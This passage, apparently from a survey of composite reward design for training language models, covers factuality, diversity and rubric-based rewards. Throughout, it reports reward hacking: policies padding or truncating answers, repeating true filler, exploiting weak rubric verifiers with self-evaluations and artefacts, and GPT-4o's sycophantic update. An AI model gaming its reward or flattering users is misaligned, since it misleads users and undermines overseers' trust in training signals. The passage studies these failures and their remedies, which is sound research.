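Imitation alone raised Qwen3-8B's F1@K from 65.6 to 69.1, and the second stage raised it to 70.6. Over both stages, precision rose from 60.2 to 69.7 and recall fell from 79.4 to 76.8. The model's answers became 63 percent shorter, so much of the removed text evidently contained few supported claims. The method has no reward for the policy to exploit, but both the training labels and the evaluation come from VeriScore, so neither penalises claims that are true but irrelevant.

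### Paying for information as well

Another way to prevent empty answers is to put a price on them. Wang and colleagues combined their all-or-nothing factual term with two penalties:

$$R = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

Here $f_{\text{claim}}$ is the factual term. The format penalty covers faults such as garbled text and meaningless repetition. For the information-density penalty, an LLM judge gives 1 to an answer that responds to the question with no extra detail, 0.5 to one with some additional relevant information, and 0 to a rich and comprehensive one.

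A bare but correct answer scores 0.8, while a comprehensive answer with one mistake scores 0. If each claim has a 98 percent chance of being right, a 10-claim answer is entirely correct about 82 percent of the time, so a bare one scores 0.82 − 0.2, or 0.62, on average. A comprehensive answer has a higher average only if it makes 23 claims or fewer. At 50 claims it averages 0.36, so the 0.2 penalty for a bare answer is too small to make a long answer worth the risk.

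This is consistent with how much shorter the answers became in training. However, one variant, in which the model also wrote a summary of its reasoning for the judge to check, did better on biographies. Qwen3-4B's biographies in that variant had 8.0 claims, of which 75.7 percent were correct, or about 6.1 correct claims per biography, compared with 4.8 before training. The number of correct claims still fell on the other two long-answer benchmarks.

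In Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning, Li and colleagues at Baidu reward coverage directly. They build the checklist of facts for each prompt by sampling eight answers from the starting model, checking the claims against Wikipedia, and keeping the supported claims that are important and not duplicates. They also use the checked claims to train the small model that estimates truthfulness, so scoring an answer during training requires no searches.

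They tested the checklist and truthfulness terms separately on Qwen2.5-14B. In the table, recall is measured against a fixed target of 32 supported claims, and win rate is measured against the starting model.

| Factual terms in the reward | FActScore, biographies | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
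| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |

When the reward measured only truthfulness, the model made fewer errors but said much less, and the judge usually preferred the starting model's answers. When the reward included both terms, precision rose and recall did not fall. The very high win rates are partly due to a weak opponent, a pretrained model given only ten examples of how to answer.

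A further experiment suggests that a simpler coverage term can achieve much of the checklist method's gain in win rate. Li and colleagues started from a model that already wrote in an assistant's style. Training it with FActScore as the graded factual reward gave a win rate of 29.6 percent on LongFact. The win rate was 70.3 percent when the reward also counted claims, and 79.3 percent with the checklist method. The judge may have preferred longer answers, but precision on LongWiki was also slightly higher with the checklist than with the claim count (59.7 against 56.8 percent).

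Padding raises the reward less with the checklist than with a claim count, since restating a fact doesn't cover another item. But if all eight sampled answers omitted something essential, the recall term wouldn't reward the policy for including it.

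## Does adding a term to stop one exploit open another?

Adding a term to stop one exploit sometimes opens another. In the clearest recorded case, *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), T5-Large, a 0.7-billion-parameter model, was trained to write a short explanation, called a rationale, and then answer a question. The rationales are only a sentence or two long, so the task is far from essay writing, but each step from one exploit to the next is easy to follow.

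The model first imitated rationales written by GPT-3. It then trained with a method that repeatedly samples rationales, scores them, sorts them into bins from worst to best, and puts a marker for its bin in front of each one. The model learns which texts go with which marker, and at test time it receives the marker for the best bin. MARIO, the version for several rewards, has a separate set of markers for each reward and never adds the scores together, so the failures below can't come from a high score on one reward making up for a low score on another.

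In a side experiment on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, the researchers wanted to reward factual accuracy. A dedicated fact checker was too slow because every score required a call to a web service, so they asked a larger language model whether the small model's rationale was factually correct and used its probability of answering "yes" as the reward. The small model began to repeat true statements that didn't help answer the question. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote, "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat."

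To stop the repetition, Ramnath and colleagues added a reward for lexical diversity. They measured diversity as the product of distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4, which are the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences in a text that are distinct.

The model then wrote incomplete rationales. When asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to experience hypothermia, it wrote only that hypothermia is a condition in which the body can't produce enough heat. This is roughly true and repeats nothing, but it omits the deciding fact that Venus is extremely hot.

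The diversity formula suggests why a model might stop early. The snow leopard rationale scores about 0.22 for diversity, and deleting its second sentence raises the score to 1. Replacing that sentence with one about swimming would raise the score just as much, but stopping early is safer because the new sentence might be false and lower the factual reward.

The evidence is thin because the paper gives only one example of each failure and no rates. It also shows similar repetition from FLAN-T5-XL, a larger model that was not trained on these rewards ("Fiat Chrysler is a brand of automobiles. Fiat Chrysler is a brand of cars."). Some of the repetition may therefore come from a general tendency of weak models that the factual reward made worse.

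A patch can also stop the extreme form of an exploit and leave a milder one. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues tested a reward given only to answers in which every factual sentence had support. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, answers shrank sharply within a few steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The final model still made only 8.6 factual claims per answer, down from 19.4 before training. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues reduced the reward for off-topic padding, the policy switched to padding related to the prompt.

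### What happens to the qualities a reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a theory of why stopping one exploit can open another. It models a world with $L$ qualities that a person cares about. More of each is better, but limited resources rule out having more of everything. The reward counts only $J < L$ of these qualities, and an optimiser keeps changing the world to raise the reward.

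The first result is that if the optimisation process settles, every quality omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted quality were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded quality and earn more reward, so the process would not have settled.

Whether the person ends up worse off depends on two further conditions. First, an extreme change in any direction must eventually be either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, if $C(s) \le 0$ means that state $s$ is possible and $U(s)$ is its value to the person, the set

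$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and} \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact for every level $u$. Second, at least one omitted quality must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimisation eventually pushes the person's overall value below any given level.

Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero. The best outcome is then 5 for each, or 20 in total. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total is 14.1.

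The same arithmetic gives a total of 10 if the reward counts one quality and 17.3 if it counts three. The theory therefore implies that each added term leaves people better off but moves the damage to the qualities the reward still omits, which fall to zero.

A 400-word explanation of why leaves change colour has to divide its words among facts, the reasoning that connects them, examples and caveats. If the reward counts only supported facts, the policy earns more reward by replacing the reasoning with more facts. If the designer adds a term for reasoning, the policy loses the least reward by cutting examples and caveats instead.

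However, the theory applies only loosely to text generation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the reward measures the qualities it includes correctly, so their results cover omitted qualities but not scoring errors. They also assume that more of an included quality always earns more reward. But a format check or a target range for length adds no further reward once the answer meets it, so the policy then gains nothing by sacrificing other qualities for it. Their optimiser also runs until the reward can rise no further, whereas real training often stops after a few hundred steps.

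Sometimes a model's answer is limited by knowledge rather than length. The model that explained hypothermia had room for a sentence about Venus, but it probably lacked reliable knowledge, so every extra sentence risked an error. A model with more knowledge can write answers that are both more complete and more accurate. Qualities of a text can also support each other, as when a good example makes an essay clearer and more convincing without adding words.

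Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted qualities at their starting level while the optimiser improves the others. A KL penalty is a crude version of this, because it discourages good changes as well as bad ones. The second is to keep revising the reward. The designer rewards the qualities that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, lets the optimiser improve them slightly, and then chooses again. They prove that this raises overall value if the steps are small and the optimiser wastes nothing. By this reasoning, it is sensible to add a term after finding an exploit, as long as someone keeps reading the answers to find the next one.

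In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues propose a looser account, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It holds that a reward gives the same score to many answers, and training favours whichever of them is easiest to produce. A new term gives different scores to some of these answers, but many others still tie.

### Terms that conflict by nature

Some terms conflict even if every scorer is accurate. A factual question has one set of true answers, so a policy can earn a diversity reward only by rewording the answer, choosing different facts or making errors. Rewording is harmless but adds little. Choosing different facts works for a broad request, such as a biography of Marie Curie, but each biography then omits facts that the others include, which may lower its coverage.

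Suppose a policy answers "Where was Marie Curie born?" correctly with "Warsaw" three times and incorrectly with "Kraków" once. If each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it, "Kraków" scores 1 and each "Warsaw" scores 1/3. Multiplying diversity by quality, as Li and colleagues do in DARLING, helps only if the quality scorer gives the error a low enough score. If it gives "Warsaw" 0.9 and "Kraków" 0.5, the products are 0.3 and 0.5, so training favours the error.

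Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, measured a similar effect with prompting instead of training. When they sampled five answers to questions with a single correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for variety produced about two different answers on average, at most one of which can be right. They then told the model what kind of variety would be useful for each type of prompt, such as a different method for a maths problem or a different plot element for a story. With these instructions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave one answer to the single-answer questions, and variety on open-ended prompts increased.

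In preliminary training experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced DARLING's diversity classifier with judges that took the type of prompt into account. This increased useful variety further and made it possible to discourage variety on prompts with only one correct answer. Rewarding diversity equally on every prompt would suit current models poorly. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, find that models are too uniform on creative tasks but give varied, incorrect answers to factual questions.

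The conflict between diversity and general quality may be smaller than it looks. When Jain and colleagues measured diversity by vocabulary and quality with a reward model, GPT-4o's more diverse answers scored much worse. When they used measures suited to each type of prompt, the difference in quality was negligible. They left the single-answer questions out of this comparison, so it doesn't show that diversity is compatible with factual accuracy.

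Requiring a format limits variety of form, but its effect on content is less clear. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared prompts in a standard chat template, which marks whose turn it is, with plain prompts that contained only the instruction. The plain prompts produced more varied outputs in 41 of 45 comparisons across five models. For one set of story prompts, the average distance between Llama-3-8B's stories was 0.38 with the plain prompt and 0.19 with the template. These figures don't show whether the more varied stories were as good, and the study tested a template in the prompt rather than a reward for format.

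In reinforcement learning, however, a format reward has preserved nearly all of a model's output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares models trained from the same base model with different rewards. It treats the reward for following instructions as a format reward, and the model trained with it kept an average of 99 percent of the base model's diversity. The model rewarded for correct code kept 88 percent, and the one rewarded for mathematics fell in between. A likely reason is that a rule about form restricts content much less than a set of test cases does. A format term may therefore reduce diversity only slightly unless it dictates the structure of the whole text.

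### Two cases from large laboratories

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after the launch. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

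OpenAI's new reward term, based on user ratings, appears to have weakened an existing safeguard against an exploit, though it wasn't added to stop one. OpenAI believes that the changes together reduced the influence of its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The new term probably also encouraged sycophancy directly, because users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them.

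A new term can dilute an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Under the formula from *MO-GRPO*, the only term in a reward has a correlation of 1 with the advantage. If the designer adds an uncorrelated term with the same spread, the original term's correlation falls to 0.71. OpenAI has not given the weights or spreads of its rewards, so this only illustrates the mechanism. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the rating term's effect from those of the changes to memory and data.

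OpenAI's tests before launch could easily have missed the problem. The company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings would probably do well on such a test even if its answers were no better. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It later added sycophancy tests and said such problems would block future launches. Even so, later that year OpenAI did not at first notice the reward behind ChatGPT's goblin metaphors.

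DeepSeek went through a longer series of corrections. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its first reasoning model, learned only from rules for accuracy and format. It solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, *DeepSeek-R1* describes an additional term:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning}}$$

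In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's language became steadily less consistent without the language-consistency term and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same, but coding scores were slightly lower with the term. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer readable reasoning.

Rules also couldn't score general requests, so the company added reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so an answer received only one of these two scores and a high score on one could not offset a low score on the other. The full reward in the last stage of training was

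$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

where $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ comes from the rules and $R_{\text{general}}$ adds a reward model's score to a format score.

DeepSeek took precautions against known biases when it built the helpfulness model. For the 66,000 training pairs, it repeated each judgment with the answers in random order, and the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. The policy exploited the model anyway, as the falling Codeforces performance showed. DeepSeek's section on reward hacking includes no example answers, so it's unclear what the policy had learned to write.

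This time the company limited how long it used the preference-based rewards instead of adding another term. A time limit reduces the damage from flaws that nobody has identified, which a corrective term cannot address, but it also gives the policy less time to learn what the reward model gets right.

### When an added term helped

DeepSeek's reward term for writing in one language shows that an added term can work with only a small side effect. Keeping to one language doesn't make most answers worse, and a program can check for it fairly reliably.

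Ramnath and colleagues' main experiments are more informative, because they used the diversity formula successfully. There they combined it with three other rewards, for plausibility, for a correct final answer, and for consistency. Consistency measures how much the rationale helps a second model find the correct answer:

$$\text{Consistency} = P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question, rationale}) - P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question})$$

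The factual and diversity rewards penalised particular faults, while the consistency reward measured whether the rationale helped answer the question. "The snow leopard is a cat" would score poorly on consistency because it says almost nothing about swimming. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 57.6 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 65.1 percent, and human annotators preferred only the new rationale for 83 percent of the questions. On the other four datasets, that share was between 67 and 75 percent.

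The relevance term in Chen and colleagues' factual reward also relied on a judge's assessment of the whole answer. It helped in their work but made almost no difference in Amatya and colleagues' smaller reproduction.

Wang and colleagues' study of long answers is a more systematic comparison because it changes only the reward. The all-or-nothing term for factual support has a weight of 0.5 in the last two rewards below. Another term measures how much of a checklist of relevant points the answer covers. In the last reward, this coverage term has a weight of 0.4, and a judge's preference for the new answer over the original model's has a weight of 0.1. The results are for Qwen3-4B.

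| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage (0–1) | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 0.46 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.33 | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.55 | 37.6% |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 0.48 | 18.0% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 0.50 | 29.2% |

Training on any single term worsened the qualities that term left out, as the theory of omitted qualities would suggest. Only the reward with all three terms improved on the starting model on every measure, and this was also true for the Llama model. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the sum giving partial credit, since an answer with one unsupported sentence can still earn up to 0.5 for coverage and preference.

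Although the averages improved with the three-term reward, the share of fully supported answers fell from about 10 percent to zero when Qwen3-4B had to write biographies from memory. The gains came from the other three benchmarks, especially those that supplied a source text. The coverage term may have led the model to address points it had no information about.

Diversity terms have worked best when bad answers received no reward for diversity, as with the correctness gate that Hu and colleagues used in mathematics. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for counting variety only among correct solutions. Under the paper's assumptions, this does better on both correctness and diversity than a standard bonus for randomness in every answer.

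A gate may not always be necessary. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to ordinary training on human preferences. On a summarisation task, diversity rose by 17 percent for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 6 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. On general instructions, the larger model's diversity also improved, while its reward-model score fell by only 0.01. Because the reward model scores the whole answer, it is harder to earn the novelty reward with obvious padding, but quality could still fall in ways the reward model can't detect.

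## Do detailed grading checklists stop reward hacking?

A reward with three or four terms can leave out most of what makes an answer good, and an obvious response is to add many more terms. A rubric does this with a separate list of criteria for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual rubric reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores, which makes it a composite reward with many small terms. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed a sample of 500 prompts whose rubrics had an average of about 26 criteria.

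A rubric lets a person see where an answer lost marks, which a reward model's single score doesn't show. Narrow questions, such as whether an essay names two pigments, should also be easier to judge than whether the essay is good. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* applies this idea to following instructions. The method extracts a checklist from each instruction, has AI judges and small programs score the items, and combines the scores into a reward.

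### From criteria to a score

For each criterion $k$, a verifier decides whether it holds for the answer ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). A criterion with a positive weight $w_k$ describes something desirable, and one with a negative weight describes a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues use the formula

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

so an answer earns credit for each desirable feature it has and each fault it avoids. Here is an invented rubric for the prompt about autumn leaves, applied to two essays:

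| Criterion | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that chlorophyll breaks down in autumn | 5 | yes | yes |
| Names at least two other pigments | 3 | yes | no |
| Uses language a layperson can follow | 2 | yes | yes |
| Contains a factual error | −2 | yes | no |
| Score | | 10/12 = 0.83 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

Training would favour essay A, despite its error, because the second pigment is worth more marks than accuracy. Essay A could also be three times as long as the user wanted without losing a mark, since no criterion covers length. So a rubric, like a simpler reward, can fail because the verifier misjudges a criterion or because the criteria omit something important.

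### A weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a study of both failures in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. Each domain had two runs that differed only in the verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on training, then graded the answers against the same criteria.

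On answers from the untrained model, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on about 92 percent of criteria in both domains. The weak verifier agreed on 82.9 percent in medicine and 75.8 percent in science. Most of its errors favoured the policy. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8 percent of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4 percent.

To track hacking during training, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they find the criteria that the training verifier credits now but did not credit at the previous check. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

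$$E_t = \frac{W_{\text{rejected}}}{W_{\text{new}}}$$

$W_{\text{new}}$ is the total weight of the criteria newly credited at step $t$ across 300 test prompts, and $W_{\text{rejected}}$ is the weight of those the whole panel rejects. If an answer gains credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 0.3.

| Prompts | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
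|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

These figures cover only new credits, so they don't mean that 65 percent of the medical reward was undeserved. Part of the rise may also come from how the rate is calculated. Once a policy stops improving, it earns few genuine new credits, so the verifier's random mistakes make up a larger share of all new credits.

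But other measurements support the conclusion. The weak verifier's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the score of the model trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. By this measure, even training with the weak verifier improved the model. Larger policies had the same problem. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate under the weak verifier again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

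Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using answers from older GPT-4 models. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier about 80, and the weak verifier 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The weak verifier was only about four to six points behind, but no policy had optimised these answers against it. The gap evidently mattered much more once a policy trained on the weak verifier's verdicts.

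### What the verifiers got wrong

Across the four runs, the training verifiers gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main kinds. The examples here are invented.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0 percent).** The criterion asks for two pigments and the colour each produces. The essay names both pigments but gives only one colour.
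- **Treating something implicit as explicit (34.6 percent).** The criterion asks for a statement that shorter days trigger the change. The essay says only that the change begins in September, and the verifier infers the rest.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4 percent).** The criterion asks for a statement that trees make red pigments in autumn. The essay says that some leaves contain red pigments, which is on the same topic but is a different claim.

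The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were almost the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies seem to have triggered the same few kinds of mistake more often, and these mistakes may be inherent in this kind of grading.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly whether verifiers give credit only when the required content is present. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion, deleting everything that satisfied it and leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 percent of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini's rate was thus only 11 points lower when the required content was deleted than when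 general statements were. Some answers may never have contained the required content, leaving nothing to delete, but then the original credit would have been a mistake.

### Knowing when to stop

The exploitation rate requires three expensive judges at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each test prompt. They then measure how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

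$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\,\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer $y$. The gap is normally negative. For example, if the average is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to write as though it could see the rubric, the gap rises towards zero. A designer would stop training when the gap stops rising.

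In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak verifier, the training verifier's score didn't help locate that peak because it kept rising almost to the last step.

This method assumes that the answers written with the rubric stay good, and Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two weak-verifier runs. In that check, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical prompts when given the rubric, while training with the weak verifier never raised its score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could already write answers that met most of the criteria, but it needed to be given them.

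The gap only measures progress towards the rubric. If the rubric omits something important, the gap can keep improving while the answers get worse, as happened in the runs with the strong verifier.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

For the medical run with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. When the judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same judges graded the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. The second set of judgements also included ratings from 1 to 7:

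| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A stronger verifier reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. (These figures come from a slightly different comparison than the one in the table.) In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

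The judges without rubrics still had instructions that favoured the shorter answers. Padding lowers scores on two of the five qualities they rated, conciseness and relevance. They also had to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but a judge with different instructions might have preferred the original model less often.

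The trained model may have been about as accurate per claim as before, even though its factual correctness rating fell, because the rating depended on the number of false claims. An answer with five or more got the lowest rating, whatever its length. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more of the rubric tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.18), but there was almost no correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.03). A patient reading the trained model's answers would still have seen more false statements.

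### Criteria for including and criteria for avoiding

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the criteria caused the decline. They found that criteria rewarding an answer for including something held 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria requiring it to avoid something held 8.6 percent. The last two rows below belong to the second kind.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
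|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Clear or suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something specific, such as invented eligibility rules | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

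Disclaimers improved the most, probably because one sentence advising the reader to see a doctor meets the requirement for almost any question. The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results vary across random seeds. All the judges were language models, which may miss the same flaws as the verifiers.

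They also repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. A likely reason for the smaller drop is that the answers grew less on these prompts, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. They note that HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5 percent of the weight on things to avoid, but that can't explain the smaller drop, because the model had trained on the original rubrics and the judges giving these ratings saw no rubric.

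### Hiding some of the criteria

The simplest fix keeps the same verifier and criteria. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons within the group stay fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then earns a reward only at steps that keep that criterion.

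Dropping criteria at random doesn't change which answers score best on average. What it adds is noise. If the method drops each criterion with probability $f$, and $\delta_k$ is how far an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ lies above or below the group's average, the variance of the answer's lead over its group is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2$$

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion of weight 4 and the other through four criteria of weight 1 (taking each $\delta_k$ as 1). With $f = 0.5$, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. *Rubric Dropout* therefore suggests, as an intuition rather than a proven mechanism, that the model should learn narrow tricks more slowly than broad improvements.

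The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to train Qwen3 models, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded on other benchmarks. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training prompts and reward | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
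| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. In science, the ordinary run's best checkpoint is ten points above the dropout run's later average, so stopping training there would have helped more than dropout did. The two methods could be combined.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both disappear only 25 percent of the time. A second version that groups similar criteria and drops them together did better in both domains at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than no repair, at 27.0 percent in medicine. Each condition had only one run.

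Dropout targets misjudged criteria and the shortcuts they reward, but it can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. In the evaluation, a judge from another company graded with rubrics that the policy hadn't trained on. If those rubrics also give too little weight to brevity, though, the evaluation wouldn't detect the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

### Stricter verdicts

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models at Meta to follow complicated instructions. As Mahmoud and colleagues report, the policies wrote odd artefacts and long evaluations of their own answers to fool the verifier. He, Li and colleagues responded by adding rubric criteria that penalise known tricks of this kind. They also fine-tuned the verifier on experts' judgements, because prompting an existing model to grade gave worse results.

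With the whole method, Llama 4 Maverick gained 6.7 points on the paper's benchmark of 1,645 prompts. That figure combines the effects of the new verifier, the generated rubrics and the extra criteria. The extra criteria protect the verifier only against tricks that someone has already noticed. Human experts wrote the benchmark's rubrics, which is a strength, but the judge, o3-mini, checks only the criteria in them. The prompts also deliberately avoid questions of factual accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about qualities the instructions don't cover.

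Fan and Yoon change how the verifier gives credit. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit. With MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. The credit is the lowest of the three. An answer that never asks where the patient lives should score 0 for required content and therefore receive no credit.

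The rubric part of the reward also has two factors for the whole answer:

$$R^{\text{rub}} = \min(C,\, U)\cdot\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

$C$ is the weighted credit from the criteria, $U$ measures how well evidence supports the whole answer, and $Q$ is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. A padded answer with $C = 0.9$, $U = 0.7$ and $Q = 0.4$ would get 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while a focused, fully supported answer with $C = 0.7$ would get 0.7. These factors cover some of what Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics left out, although they depend on the same judge.

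Between stages of training, MetaRubric also rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds the policy often fails. A separate term rewards responses that let a small model answer multiple-choice questions about the case.

One of the tests, PubMedQA, has an answer key, so its results don't depend on a rubric or a judge. It asks yes-no-maybe questions about medical abstracts, a very different task from writing essays. Dr. GRPO in this table is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

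| Accuracy on PubMedQA | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric's lead over Dr. GRPO, which doesn't revise the rubric, is much smaller than its lead over GRPO. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions, Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher with Dr. GRPO (13.28) than with MetaRubric (13.02), and it scored 10.56 with GRPO. Removing the evidence checks from MetaRubric lowered the score by 1.22 points, and freezing the criteria and weights lowered it by 3.17.

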